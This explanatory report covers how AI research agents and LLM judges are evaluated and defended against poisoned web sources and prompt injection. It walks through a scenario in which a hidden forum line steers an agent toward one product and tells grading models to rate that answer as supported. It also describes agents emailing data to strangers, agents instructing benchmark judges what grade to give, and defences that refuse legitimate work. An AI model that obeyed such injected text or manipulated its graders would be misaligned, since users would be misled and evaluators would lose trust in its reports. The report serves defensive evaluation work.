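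### Does trusting authoritative sources help?

Preferring authoritative sources would protect the clinic from some false pages, but an attacker can choose a prestigious name or borrow the authority of a real source. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a model generated the names of the institutions behind the false documents. Replacing low-prestige names with high-prestige ones raised the average adoption rate from 46.2% to 61.0% on the open-source systems, and from 8% to 54% on Gemini.

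Checking who owns a website would expose many of these imitations, which judging the site by its appearance would miss. A disinformation campaign called Doppelganger ran more than 700 fake news sites that copied the designs of real ones, according to Mochizuki and colleagues' 2026 follow-up. Even a reliable ownership check wouldn't help with D4, because the false post is on a genuine forum and gains credibility from the forum's reputation.

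The clinic's agent could ignore forums. Zhang and colleagues tried blocking eight user-written platforms, which prevents attacks through those sites. The average quality score of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking degrades the reports, because the score may not measure the loss of first-hand experience. Such a loss is plausible for questions about restaurants or the side effects of a drug, but their evidence doesn't show a large drop in quality. The attacker could also publish the false claim on a new website.

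### Does cross-checking help?

Cross-checking works best when honest sources discuss the same claim. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models documents containing medical misinformation. The models gave the correct answer much less often, but they could still answer well when helpful documents were also retrieved. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, honest reviews similarly protected agents from pages that merely called the third-best product the best.

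Honest sources offer no protection against an invented measure, such as the Recovery Confidence Index, because they don't mention it. No reviewer has called the index meaningless, so a search for it will mostly return pages by its promoters. The agent may treat the agreement among these pages, and the lack of contradiction, as confirmation.

How much agreement should count depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 10, and a website is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by 4. Three independent reports multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:

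- With one report, the odds are 4 to 10, a probability of 29%.
- With three independent reports, they are 64 to 10, a probability of 86%.

If two of the three websites copied the first, the probability stays at 29%. If Alder's promoter wrote all three and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the reports are no evidence, and the probability stays at 9%. An agent that counts websites would treat all these cases alike.

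Luo and colleagues tested four defences against the invented measure, using Qwen and DeepSeek:

| Defence | Attacker's product ranked first under attack | Best product ranked first without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Injection detector | 20.0% | 100% |
| Dropping follow-up searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Instructions to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
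| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% |

The injection detector flagged none of the attacker's pages. Cross-checking instructions worked best against the attack, but mainly because the agents more often declined to pick a winner. Under attack, the share of runs that chose the best product also fell, from 73.1% to 66.2%. The clinic might accept "no clear winner" when the evidence is weak, but in this experiment the honest evidence was clear.

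Bi and colleagues similarly found that prompts urging caution made agents verify more, but the extra checking rarely led them to abandon a brand they had already accepted. Zhu and colleagues tested a verification prompt, a second agent that checked the finished report, and both together. The adoption rate was 60 to 76% without a defence and 15 to 62% with both, depending on the model.

Provenance tagging, which Luo and colleagues designed, comes closest to testing for independence. If the agent searches for a term that it has seen on only one website, the software labels the resulting pages as depending on that website. The agent is then not allowed to base its conclusion on those pages alone. When the attacker mentioned the measure on two websites instead of one, the defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest checking page histories, the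 date a term first appeared and links between publishers. At the clinic, such a check might show that nobody mentioned the Recovery Confidence Index before last month.

### A security failure or a failure to weigh evidence?

Researchers disagree about how to classify these failures. Zhang and colleagues treat them as a security problem in which an attacker has a goal and limited abilities. Zhu and colleagues study almost the same behaviour but call it an "ambient reliability risk", because false documents exist online whether or not anyone is targeting an agent. Luo and colleagues include such attacks in their security survey but argue that defending against them is closer to judging credibility than to blocking injections.

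Readers often can't tell from the page alone whether it was meant to mislead. An enthusiast might sincerely believe in the Recovery Confidence Index, or Alder might have paid for the post. Alder could also publish the index openly on its own price page, D1, which many people would consider ordinary marketing. In each case, the agent makes the same mistake if it lets an unexplained score decide the recommendation, so the fix has to improve how the agent weighs evidence.

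Evaluators should still test an agent differently when it may face an attacker. Unlike ordinary misinformation, an attacker can adapt when the agent learns to ignore a false source, for example by adding a second website, as in the test of provenance tagging. An attacker can also choose subjects with few honest pages, where the invented measure worked more often. An average error rate on ordinary questions would underestimate both risks.

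The classification also affects who investigates. If the clinic's supplier refers only cases of injected instructions to its security team, that team will never see the new version of D4. The team that checks citations will see an accurate citation and have no reason to look further.

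## Manipulated judges and misleading attack scores

Evaluators often use a language model to grade an agent's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. This judge makes mistakes, such as accepting a cited passage that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. If the judge reads text that an attacker wrote, the attacker may also influence the grade. Even without manipulation, the score is misleading if the judge's rules count the wrong thing as a successful attack.

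### How one page can corrupt both the answer and its grade

Suppose the forum poster uses a second hidden line in D4 to tell any system that checks answers to treat a recommendation of Alder as well supported. The clinic's agent reads D4 and recommends Alder. A RAGAS-style judge then receives the answer along with everything the agent retrieved, including D4, and marks the recommendation as supported. The attack therefore raises the steered answer's support score.

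The agent and the judge are unlikely to fail independently. If each obeyed D4 in 10% of runs and the failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of runs. But they read the same page, so the true figure could be as high as 10%, especially if both use the same underlying model.

An attacker's text can also reach the judge through the answer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, examined WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Two of WebArena's scoring methods paste the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt without separating it from the grading instructions, so an agent could tell the judge what grade to give. The audit is about agents exploiting benchmarks, but an honest agent that quotes a hostile page could pass the page's instructions to the judge in the same way.

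Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function,

*R* = *P*(*X*, *C*),

where *X* is the material to judge, *C* is the context (such as the grading criteria) and *R* is the verdict. The formula keeps *X* and *C* apart, but the model receives them as one sequence of text, so a sentence in *X* can act as if it belonged to *C*, just as a retrieved page can instruct an agent.

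Their paper is a systematic review of security research on such judges. They screened 863 works and selected 45, published between 2020 and 2026. The review separates attacks on judges from attacks that use a judge as a tool, and also covers judges that detect threats or score security tests. One model can have several of these roles, so a judge that scores an injection test may itself be vulnerable to injection. They accepted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, which probably excluded some recent work by newcomers.

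### How often attacks on judges succeed

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested two small LLM judges on pairs of chatbot answers. They added text to one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge changed its verdict in that answer's favour.

| Added text | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
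| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| A plain instruction or persuasive sentence | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised mainly to change the judge's explanation | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Text optimised to change the final choice | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The headline result of over 30% comes from the last row. An attacker needs the judge's output probabilities to optimise the text, and the forum poster doesn't have them, so the 5% result for plain text is more relevant to D4. Both models have only three billion parameters, so we can't infer much from either figure about a large judge in 2026.

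A broader study, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 attacks and included GPT-5 among its judges. The strongest attack had a success rate of 94.55% when judges scored one answer at a time. This figure depends heavily on the definition of success. An attack on an answer counted as successful if the change in the judge's score minus the change in a separate measure of quality was above zero.

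Suppose added text lowers the quality measure of a translation from 0.8 to 0.7 and the judge's score stays the same. The adjusted change is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1, so the attack counts as a success even though the judge's score did not rise. A tiny increase also counts as a success. Averaged over seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the adjusted change was only 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1.

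When judges instead had to choose between a good translation and a deliberately flawed one, they failed to choose the good one 51% of the time under the strongest attack, about as often as if they had guessed. This measure also includes mistakes the judges would have made without an attack, though a working judge should seldom prefer the flawed translation.

Li and colleagues also compared defences on the translation task. The last column shows how well judging still worked on clean inputs or, for the detector, the share of clean inputs it let through.

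| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 60% | Not applicable |
| Markers around the text to judge | 61% | 93% |
| A warning in the judge's prompt | 62% | 93% |
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 17% | 30% |
| A language model that screens for attacks | 27% | 67% |

Markers and warnings, which require the fewest resources, had almost no effect. The two defences that worked better also rejected or distorted a large share of legitimate material. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, so a determined attacker might do better against every defence.

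### Giving the judge less to read

One safeguard is to show the judge only the claim and the passage needed to check it. To check Alder's price, the judge needs the sentence "Alder costs 6 dollars per user a month" and the relevant part of D1, but not D4.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) does something similar in a prompt-injection benchmark. When an attack's outcome is free text, software extracts the relevant field, such as the body of an email to one recipient. The judge is given only that field, not the rest of the run, and answers one yes-or-no question about it. The majority of three answers decides, though the repetition probably adds little because the model runs at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly identical.

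*LivePI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives its judge the full record of the run, including tool outputs. The judge can then assess whether the injected text influenced the agent, but it also has to read that text. A judge that sees less of the run is safer but can't assess that influence. Limiting what it sees also doesn't protect it when the passage it needs is hostile, as when an answer cites D4.

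Software can clean a document before the judge reads it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting grant applications to a standard form, which can remove instructions hidden in formatting or unusual characters. The proposed system also reports attempted injections as part of the evaluation. The conversion would not remove an instruction written as a plain sentence. An applicant is responsible for hidden text in an application, but the clinic's agent didn't write the hidden line in D4, so marking the agent down for it would be unfair.

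### Constraining the judge's output

If a judge can only return "yes", "no" or a number, its output is easier to process and it can't produce a persuasive, made-up explanation. But an attacker only needs to make it return the wrong answer. In Maloyan and colleagues' experiment, the attack aimed at the final choice worked about twice as often as the one aimed mainly at the explanation.

Jev, a commercial model, returns probabilities instead of writing text. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it in September 2026 as a detector of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including obeying injected instructions. In every question, they told Jev to treat the text as material to judge rather than as instructions. Its median AUROC was 0.886 with one general question per benchmark.

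Adding the attack prompt to the text that Jev judged changed the AUROC by at most 0.002 with the best question for each benchmark. However, the prompts targeted other models, and an attacker targeting Jev might do more damage. Jev's developer lists adversarial content as one of the model's known weaknesses. For models of this type, *FlipJev* (2026) reports universal adversarial suffixes, which are strings that can be attached to many different inputs.

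### Checking actions with software and judges with known cases

Software can check many actions without a judge. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, each check is true or false depending on the agent's tool calls and sent emails, and a formula combines the checks into a verdict. If the agent sent an email, text in D4 cannot make such a check report that it didn't. The check can still have bugs. The benchmark treats a check that crashes as false, so a crash in a check for the attacker's goal could make a successful attack look like a failure.

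An evaluator can test a judge by giving it answers whose correct grades are already known. Li and colleagues did this by generating deliberately bad answers and having people confirm the faults. The clinic's supplier could give its judge 40 answers that misstate a source, once with clean documents and once with hostile text added. Suppose the judge catches 36 of the misstatements with clean documents and 22 with hostile text. The four misses on clean documents are ordinary errors by the judge, and the hostile text accounts for a net 14 more. This method tests only the kinds of attack that the evaluator thought to include, so a perfect result doesn't guarantee that the judge will resist a new one.

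People also have to check real results. *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, compares its judge with judges from other model families, with blinded human annotators, and with a measure that uses no judge. The comparison with other families matters because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also one of the models being tested and might favour its own output. But people can check only a few cases by hand. If 1% of grades are wrong because of manipulation, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. It is better to check cases where two scoring methods disagree.

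### Prevented and introduced failures

Once an agent has read hostile text, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Gupta and Tembey don't count an answer as a success if it quotes, translates, warns about or refuses an injected instruction. *INFUSE* requires the injection to influence the agent's actions or decisions. Many tests of poisoned sources use string matching, a cruder rule that counts any response containing the attacker's false answer.

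Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how much this choice matters. Their method, Aligned RAG Evaluation, runs each question under four conditions and keeps the model, its settings and the attacker's chosen answer the same:

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | Clean answer | Effect of the defence alone |
| Poisoned documents | Effect of the attack alone | Effect of the attack and the defence together |

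An answer is positive if it gives the attacker's chosen answer under the scoring rule in use. The method then calculates four shares or differences over all the questions:

- **Prevented failures (*P*)** are questions where the poisoned answer is positive without the defence and negative with it.
- **Introduced failures (*J*)** are questions where the poisoned answer is negative without the defence and positive with it.
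- **Net reduction** is *N* = *P* − *J*.
- **Clean-query change (*H*)** is the positive rate on clean documents with the defence, minus the rate without it. A value above zero means that the defence causes errors even when nobody attacks.

A defence for the clinic could cause such errors by accident. For example, a filter might discard D2 because it is the only document that mentions Alder's outages. The agent would then have less reason to avoid Alder and might recommend it without any attack, which would raise *H*.

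*N* equals the attack success rate without the defence minus the rate with it, so an evaluator who reports both rates already has *N*. Separating *P* from *J* also shows how many answers the defence made worse.

### Twenty prevented, twenty introduced

The main experiment used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article, and 100 from Natural Questions. The attacker's passages contained false statements but no instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered from the top five retrieved passages.

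Dahal and Xiong tested three defences. The first, a version of TrustRAG, filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts. The second, KeywordAgg, answers from separate passages and combines the keywords. The third is a prompt that tells the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

On HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage per question, string matching gave TrustRAG these results:

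- *P* = 20 of 100
- *J* = 20 of 100
- *N* = 20 − 20 = 0
- *H* = 29 − 17 = 12 percentage points

The attack succeeded on 60 questions without the defence and on 60 with it. Someone who counted only the failures that TrustRAG prevented could claim that it had stopped 20 of the 60 successful attacks, or a third.

Dahal and Xiong also calculate *N* + *H*, which measures how much a defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean results. Here the gap shrank from 60 − 17 = 43 points to 60 − 29 = 31. The 12-point improvement came entirely from more positive answers on clean documents, so Dahal and Xiong warn against using the sum alone.

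They then read all 40 pairs of answers in which the string-matching result had changed. Sixteen of the 20 prevented failures were genuine, but only six of the 20 introduced failures were. In the other 14, the model had named the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. String matching would also count an agent as fooled if it wrote "One review claims that Birch had ten outages, but I found no support for this."

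TrustRAG is especially prone to this error because it often gives long explanations. Its median answer on a separate set of questions was 170.5 words. An agent that discusses a false claim can therefore score worse than one that ignores it, although a reader would probably learn more from the discussion.

After the corrections, the 40 pairs show a net reduction of 16 − 6 = 10. The true reduction could be larger, because the review left out another 40 questions on which both answers contained the false string. On some of those, the answer without the defence may have endorsed the claim and the answer with the defence may have rejected it.

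### How the ranking changed

Dahal and Xiong also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. They gave the judge the question, the attacker's answer, the correct answer and the model's output, but not the retrieved passages or the name of the defence. The table gives the number of positive answers out of 100, with one poisoned passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsement | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsement |
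|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Cautious prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG is clearly the best defence on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions when attacks are scored by endorsement, but under string matching it is no better than no defence on HotpotQA and slightly worse than KeywordAgg on Natural Questions. The cautious prompt made results worse under both scoring rules, so asking a model to be careful is not a safe default.

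The judge was unsure about 9 to 13% of the answers in the table, and the endorsement columns exclude those answers. The ranking doesn't depend on them. Even if every uncertain TrustRAG answer endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG's totals would be 21 and 18, still below KeywordAgg's 34 and 20.

In a blind check of 95 answers, the judge gave a definite verdict on 69 and agreed with human labels on 64 of those. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, so agreement may be higher on typical answers. They also did the labelling themselves, so a check by outsiders would be more convincing.

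A low endorsement score also doesn't show that the answers are useful. For 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't classify TrustRAG's answer as correct or incorrect. TrustRAG may therefore avoid false claims partly by giving vague answers.

### Removing the poisoned passages

String matching found the attacker's answer in 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers even with clean documents and no defence. To find the failures that the attack caused, Dahal and Xiong first looked for cases where the attacker's answer appeared with poisoned documents but not with clean ones. It appeared in 60 answers with poisoned documents, and 46 of these were new. They then removed the poisoned passages from those 46 cases, kept the other passages in the same order and retrieved no replacements. The attacker's answer disappeared in 45 of the 46.

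They also gave the model one poisoned passage at a time, with no other documents. A single passage was enough to produce the attacker's answer for 57 of the 60 questions, and for all 96 positive answers in the test with five poisoned passages per question. In that test, the poisoned passages had filled all five places in the context, so removing them left the model to answer from memory.

In a separate test, the researchers looked for false answers that require both an honest passage and a poisoned one. They ran each question with both passages, with each one alone, and with neither. Of 311 questions, 27 led to the attacker's answer, but only seven of those needed both passages. In 17, the poisoned passage alone was enough. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none of the false answers needed both. All these removal tests use string matching, so some answers counted as the attacker's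 may have mentioned the false claim only to reject it.

### Limits of the comparison

Dahal and Xiong compared the defences on an old 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only for the attacks, and a third model, Mistral-7B, only for attacks and detectors. Groups of ten questions shared poisoned passages, so the 100 questions provide less evidence than 100 independent cases would. The defences were adaptations, so the original systems could perform differently.

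The results also depended on the number of poisoned passages. With five per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG reduced string matches from 96 to 32, but with one it achieved no net reduction. By contrast, a detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one passage and none of 96 with five, using the same threshold.

A software error also nearly distorted the comparison. An early version of the test saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, which made the defence look far better than it was. Recovering the complete responses raised KeywordAgg's string-match count on HotpotQA from 23 to 60 with one poisoned passage, and from 26 to 91 with five.

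Each question in this study has a specific false answer to look for, but that check wouldn't work on the clinic's steered answer, where every sentence is true or a matter of opinion. An evaluator could instead ask a judge whether the answer recommends Alder and whether it mentions Alder's outages. The judge could answer both questions from the agent's text, without reading D4.

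## Combining the evaluations before and after release

No single method finds all six ways a cited answer can fail, so developers have to combine several. The table shows what each method can find when it works well. "Sometimes" means the result depends on the case or on how the evaluator sets up the test.

| Failure | Link and support check | Deletion test | Injection test | Run-time detector | Source assessment |
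|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citation | Detects | Sometimes | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Unused citation | Misses | Sometimes | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Steered answer | Misses | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Misses |
| Poisoned source without instructions, cited accurately | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Sometimes |
| Laundered citation | Detects | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Misses |
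| Unauthorised action beside a sound answer | Misses | Sometimes | Detects | Detects | Misses |

Injection tests can show that an agent is vulnerable, but they can't be used to check an answer the clinic has already received. They detect steering only if someone scores the text of the answers.

A deletion test exposes some unsupported citations. If the model made up a claim and cited D2 for it, the claim will probably survive when the evaluator removes D2. The test doesn't expose a claim based on a misreading of D2, because that claim will disappear along with D2, just as a well-supported claim would.

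Source assessment misses laundered citations because the cited source is trustworthy. It also misses steering, since D4 gets the same poor rating whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A support check catches laundering only if it compares each claim with the document cited for that claim, which some commercial checks don't do.

### Two good scores can hide successful attacks

Suppose a developer attacks an agent in 1,000 test runs and scores each run twice, once for support and once for whether the attack succeeded. These are the invented results:

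| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations pass | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Citations fail | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The citations pass the support check in 94% of runs, and the agent resists the attack in 93%. The average of these scores is 93.5%, but only 88% of runs pass both tests. The average also doesn't show that 60 of the 70 successful attacks produced answers with sound citations. A developer who relied on the support check to catch attacks would miss 86% of the successful ones.

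A second agent could have the same two scores with 930 runs that pass both tests, 10 successful attacks that pass the support check, and 60 runs that fail both. The support check would catch 60 of this agent's 70 successful attacks. If a share *s* of runs pass the support check and a share *r* resist the attack, the share that pass both can be anywhere from *s* + *r* − 1 to the smaller of *s* and *r*, which is 87% to 93% here. Developers should therefore report the number of runs with each of the four combinations of results, because the two scores are the same for both agents.

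For the first agent, a failed citation is still a useful warning of a successful attack. The attack succeeded in 10 of the 60 runs with failed citations (17%), compared with 60 of the other 940 (6%). Reviewers with little time could start with those 60 runs, but if they stopped there, they would find only a seventh of the successful attacks.

The 88% applies only to attacked runs. Most customers' questions probably never meet an attack, so the developer also needs results from clean runs.

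### Matched tests before release

Parts of the following procedure come from published guidance, which is cited where it applies. The rest is a recommendation based on the citation and prompt-injection experiments, and no standards body has adopted it.

The developer starts with the threat model. For the clinic's agent, the forum poster should come first because the search already returns that thread. Published attack rates are a poor substitute for testing the developer's own product. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed ran a poisoning test from start to finish on a commercial research agent.

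Next, the developer collects questions like those customers ask, including close choices such as Alder or Birch, and runs each one with clean and attacked documents. Some of the attacked documents should contain injected instructions, and others should contain misleading content but no instructions. If the agent has a defence, the developer also runs each question with both sets of documents while the defence is turned off, which gives the four conditions that Dahal and Xiong used. They have released software that records these results for each question and prepares cases for people to review.

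The developer then scores each kind of failure separately and sets a limit for each. The limits below are invented examples for the clinic's agent.

| Score | What the evaluator checks | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Whether each cited page backs its claim | At least 95% of citations, in both clean and attacked runs |
| Omissions | How many facts from a prepared list the answer includes | Attacked answers include at least 95% as many as clean ones |
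| Verdict change | How much more often the agent recommends the attacker's product | A rise of at most 3 percentage points |
| Unauthorised actions | Whether the agent sends, buys or discloses anything the user didn't want | None in 3,000 attacked runs |
| False refusals | How often the agent refuses a legitimate question | At most 2% of clean runs |

An agent that exceeds any one limit isn't ready for release. Unauthorised actions have the strictest limit because the clinic can reject bad advice but can't take back a staff list the agent has emailed to a stranger. 3,000 independent runs without an unauthorised action only rule out rates above about 0.1%, so the agent also needs permission rules that limit the damage from a successful attack.

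The limit on false refusals stops a developer from making the agent look secure by having it refuse difficult questions. The omissions score needs its own limit because hidden text could make the agent leave Alder's outages out of an answer without changing the recommendation.

### How many matched questions are enough?

A small test can't show whether an agent meets a limit of three percentage points. Suppose the developer runs 400 matched pairs. Under attack, the recommendation switches to Alder in 14 pairs and away from it in 6. The net rise is 8 in 400, or two percentage points.

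Let *b* be the share of pairs that switch towards the attacker's product, *c* the share that switch away, and *n* the number of pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √{[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*}.

With *b* = 0.035, *c* = 0.015 and *n* = 400, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. The true rise could therefore be as high as 4.2 points, so these results don't show that the agent meets the limit. With the same switching rates, narrowing the margin to one point would take about 1,900 pairs.

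In Dahal and Xiong's results, TrustRAG's net reduction on the 100 HotpotQA questions was zero, with a 95% interval from a 12-point increase to a 13-point reduction. KeywordAgg also had no net effect, because it prevented 15 matches and introduced 15. With so many answers switching in both directions, 100 questions are too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

### Repeating the tests after a change

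Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends recording baseline measures, such as the injection detection rate, and running security tests automatically throughout development. This can show when a new feature or model has made the agent less secure. AWS also suggests separate tests for poisoned context, instructions that pass from one agent to another, and attacks spread over several messages.

The developer should repeat the matched tests after any change to the model, prompt, search software or document collection. A new ranking model could move D4 from seventh place to third, so that the agent reads the hidden line for the first time. If the agent searches the public web, the document collection changes every day, so scheduled tests are necessary even if the developer changes nothing.

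### What NIST and OWASP have published

Neither NIST nor OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has set a pass mark for agents like the clinic's. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST gave the project this name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Two of the project's five proposed use cases concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups. The only outline available for download, from January 2026, covers predictive AI.

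In the same month, CAISI used a Federal Register notice (2026) to ask for examples and best practices on agent security. The responses may inform later guidelines.

NIST concludes from CAISI's early experiments on agent hijacking that shared tests need continual expansion as well as adaptive attacks. It defines hijacking as injected instructions that cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. A test built on this definition would cover the theft of the staff list but might miss a case where the agent only recommends Alder in its answer.

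OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first on the list, and misinformation is a separate entry. A team using the list could test for both without counting how often a successful injection produces a well-cited answer.

The clinic also can't tell from the ranking how likely an attack is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although they have relatively few recorded cases.

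SC Media reports that OWASP's advice on detecting injection includes the "RAG Triad". This set of three checks tests whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether that text supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. The checks could expose an injection that takes the answer off topic, such as the false copyright notice with a request for a poem about corn, but the steered clinic answer would probably pass all three.

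### Support checks and injection filters on Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft and Amazon offer support checks and injection filters as separate features. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists both. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* says the support check measures how far an output is based on the information provided. Amazon's are part of Bedrock, its service for running language models.

| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
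|---|---|---|
| Support check | Groundedness detection | Contextual grounding check |
| Injection filter | Prompt Shields | Prompt-attack filter |
| Text the injection filter reads | User input and tool responses, if the developer selects them | Depends on how the developer labels the text |
| Response to a suspected attack | Label or block | Report or block |

Microsoft designed part of Prompt Shields for documents. One of its attack categories covers commands to hide or push particular information, which fits the hidden line in D4 well. The developer has to make sure the filter scans tool responses, because a filter that scans only the user's input would pass the clinic's question and miss D4. Microsoft's description gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the developer has to measure them.

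Developers who use both Bedrock features can accidentally exclude retrieved documents from the injection filter. They label the documents as grounding sources so that the support check can compare the answer with them. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, documents with only this label skip every other filter, including the one for prompt attacks. If the clinic's supplier gives D1 to D4 only this label, the support check will process the hidden line but the injection filter won't. Adding a second label to each document makes both features process it.

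Like RAGAS, Bedrock's support check combines all the grounding sources, so it can miss laundered citations. To catch them, the supplier needs another check that compares each claim only with the document it cites.

The check accepts answers of up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 English words, so the supplier would have to split a long research report. It scores each answer and blocks those below a threshold that the developer chooses. With the "Classic" setting, any information that the sources don't state lowers the score, even a reasonable inference, so the honest recommendation of Birch could lose points. The "Standard" setting can handle answers that contain reasoning.

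A routine configuration update can undo this choice, because Bedrock returns to Classic if the developer leaves out the setting. The same answer can score differently under the two settings, so the agent might start blocking good recommendations. AWS advises testing the thresholds again after changing the setting. Developers should also rerun the matched tests after any change to the filters.

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as prompts written by users, and warns that for some kinds of request the Bedrock injection filter does nothing unless the developer tags the text. Yet AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* recommends running this filter on all retrieved content before it enters the agent's context, and calls retrieval the most commonly missed source of attacks. The filter may work well on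 web pages, but a developer shouldn't assume it detects hidden text in a forum thread as reliably as a user's attempt to override the rules.

An agent's actions still need to be checked when either vendor's filter is in use. AWS explains that Bedrock's guardrails screen the model's inputs and outputs, but tool use happens outside that boundary and needs its own checks. Microsoft (2025) also limits the damage from injections that get past its filters by restricting access to data, asking users for consent and blocking known ways of sending data out.

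### Checks on live answers

After release, the supplier can run some checks on every answer, such as opening the links, checking that the linked pages support the answer, scanning each page for injected instructions before the model reads it, and applying fixed rules to tool calls. For example, a rule could require a person to approve any email to an address the clinic didn't provide.

Deletion tests take more computation, so the supplier should run them only on a small random sample, on risky answers, and on answers that trigger an alert from another check. An answer is risky if it could lead to an expensive or dangerous decision, if the choice was close, or if the agent read pages that anyone can edit. The random sample is needed because some steered answers will show none of these signs.

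Suppose the supplier's agent writes 10,000 answers a month and reads four documents for each. Testing every answer with one rerun per document would take 40,000 extra runs. Testing a random 1% and another 2% that look risky would take 1,200 extra runs, or 12% more. Both figures are minimums, because an agent whose answers vary between runs may need several reruns per document. Once the supplier has measured the normal range of the causal citation gap for its own model, it can also flag answers with an unusually large gap.

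Another easy check is to count recommendations across customers, which can reveal a pattern that no single answer shows. If the agent recommended Alder in 30% of comparisons last month and 45% this month, with no change in price or performance, someone should find out which documents were new. A change in the model could also explain the rise, and an attack on only a few customers wouldn't show up in the total.

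Scheduled adversarial tests should continue after release. Testers can place hostile pages in a private copy of the search results, so that nobody else's agent reads those pages, and add new attacks as researchers publish them. AWS recommends adjusting its filters every month or quarter using samples of real traffic. Those samples may contain few attacks or none, so they mainly show whether the filters are blocking legitimate pages.

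### Cost, delay and false refusals

False refusals add up when developers combine several filters. Suppose the support check wrongly blocks 3% of good answers, the injection filter 2% and the action check 1%. If their errors are independent, the share of good answers that reach the user is

0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.941.

The agent would refuse nearly 6% of good answers, even though no single filter refused more than 3%. Each extra filter raises this refusal rate, but it makes the agent safer only if it catches failures that the others miss. Two support checks from different vendors might catch more misread sources, but both would approve the steered clinic answer.

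AWS recommends blocking even low-confidence matches for prompt attacks, because the damage could be severe. This would often interrupt the ordinary work of an agent that reads hundreds of pages, since nearly all of its alerts are likely to be false. AWS also warns that false alarms can lead teams to weaken their filters or turn them off, although this warning concerns vague definitions of forbidden topics, not prompt attacks.

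When there are too many false alarms, Microsoft suggests labelling suspicious content instead of blocking it. The clinic's agent could finish the comparison and attach a warning, but a person would still have to approve any email or order. The clinic might ignore the warning and buy Alder anyway.

Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from scanning. This makes sense for documents that only the clinic's own staff can edit. It would be a mistake for a respected forum, because the person who posts in D4 is not the forum's owner.

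Very strict defences can make an agent useless for open-ended work. Sequeira and colleagues cite a test in which CaMeL, a defence that derives the expected steps from the user's request and enforces them, completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn. A research agent would probably have similar problems, because it often learns what to search for next from the pages it reads.

Some defences also make the input longer. Spotlighting, an optional part of Prompt Shields, marks documents as less trustworthy by converting them to base-64, which writes data using 64 characters. Base-64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so an English document becomes about a third longer. Microsoft warns that this can raise costs and push a large document past the model's input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its reply, which can confuse users.

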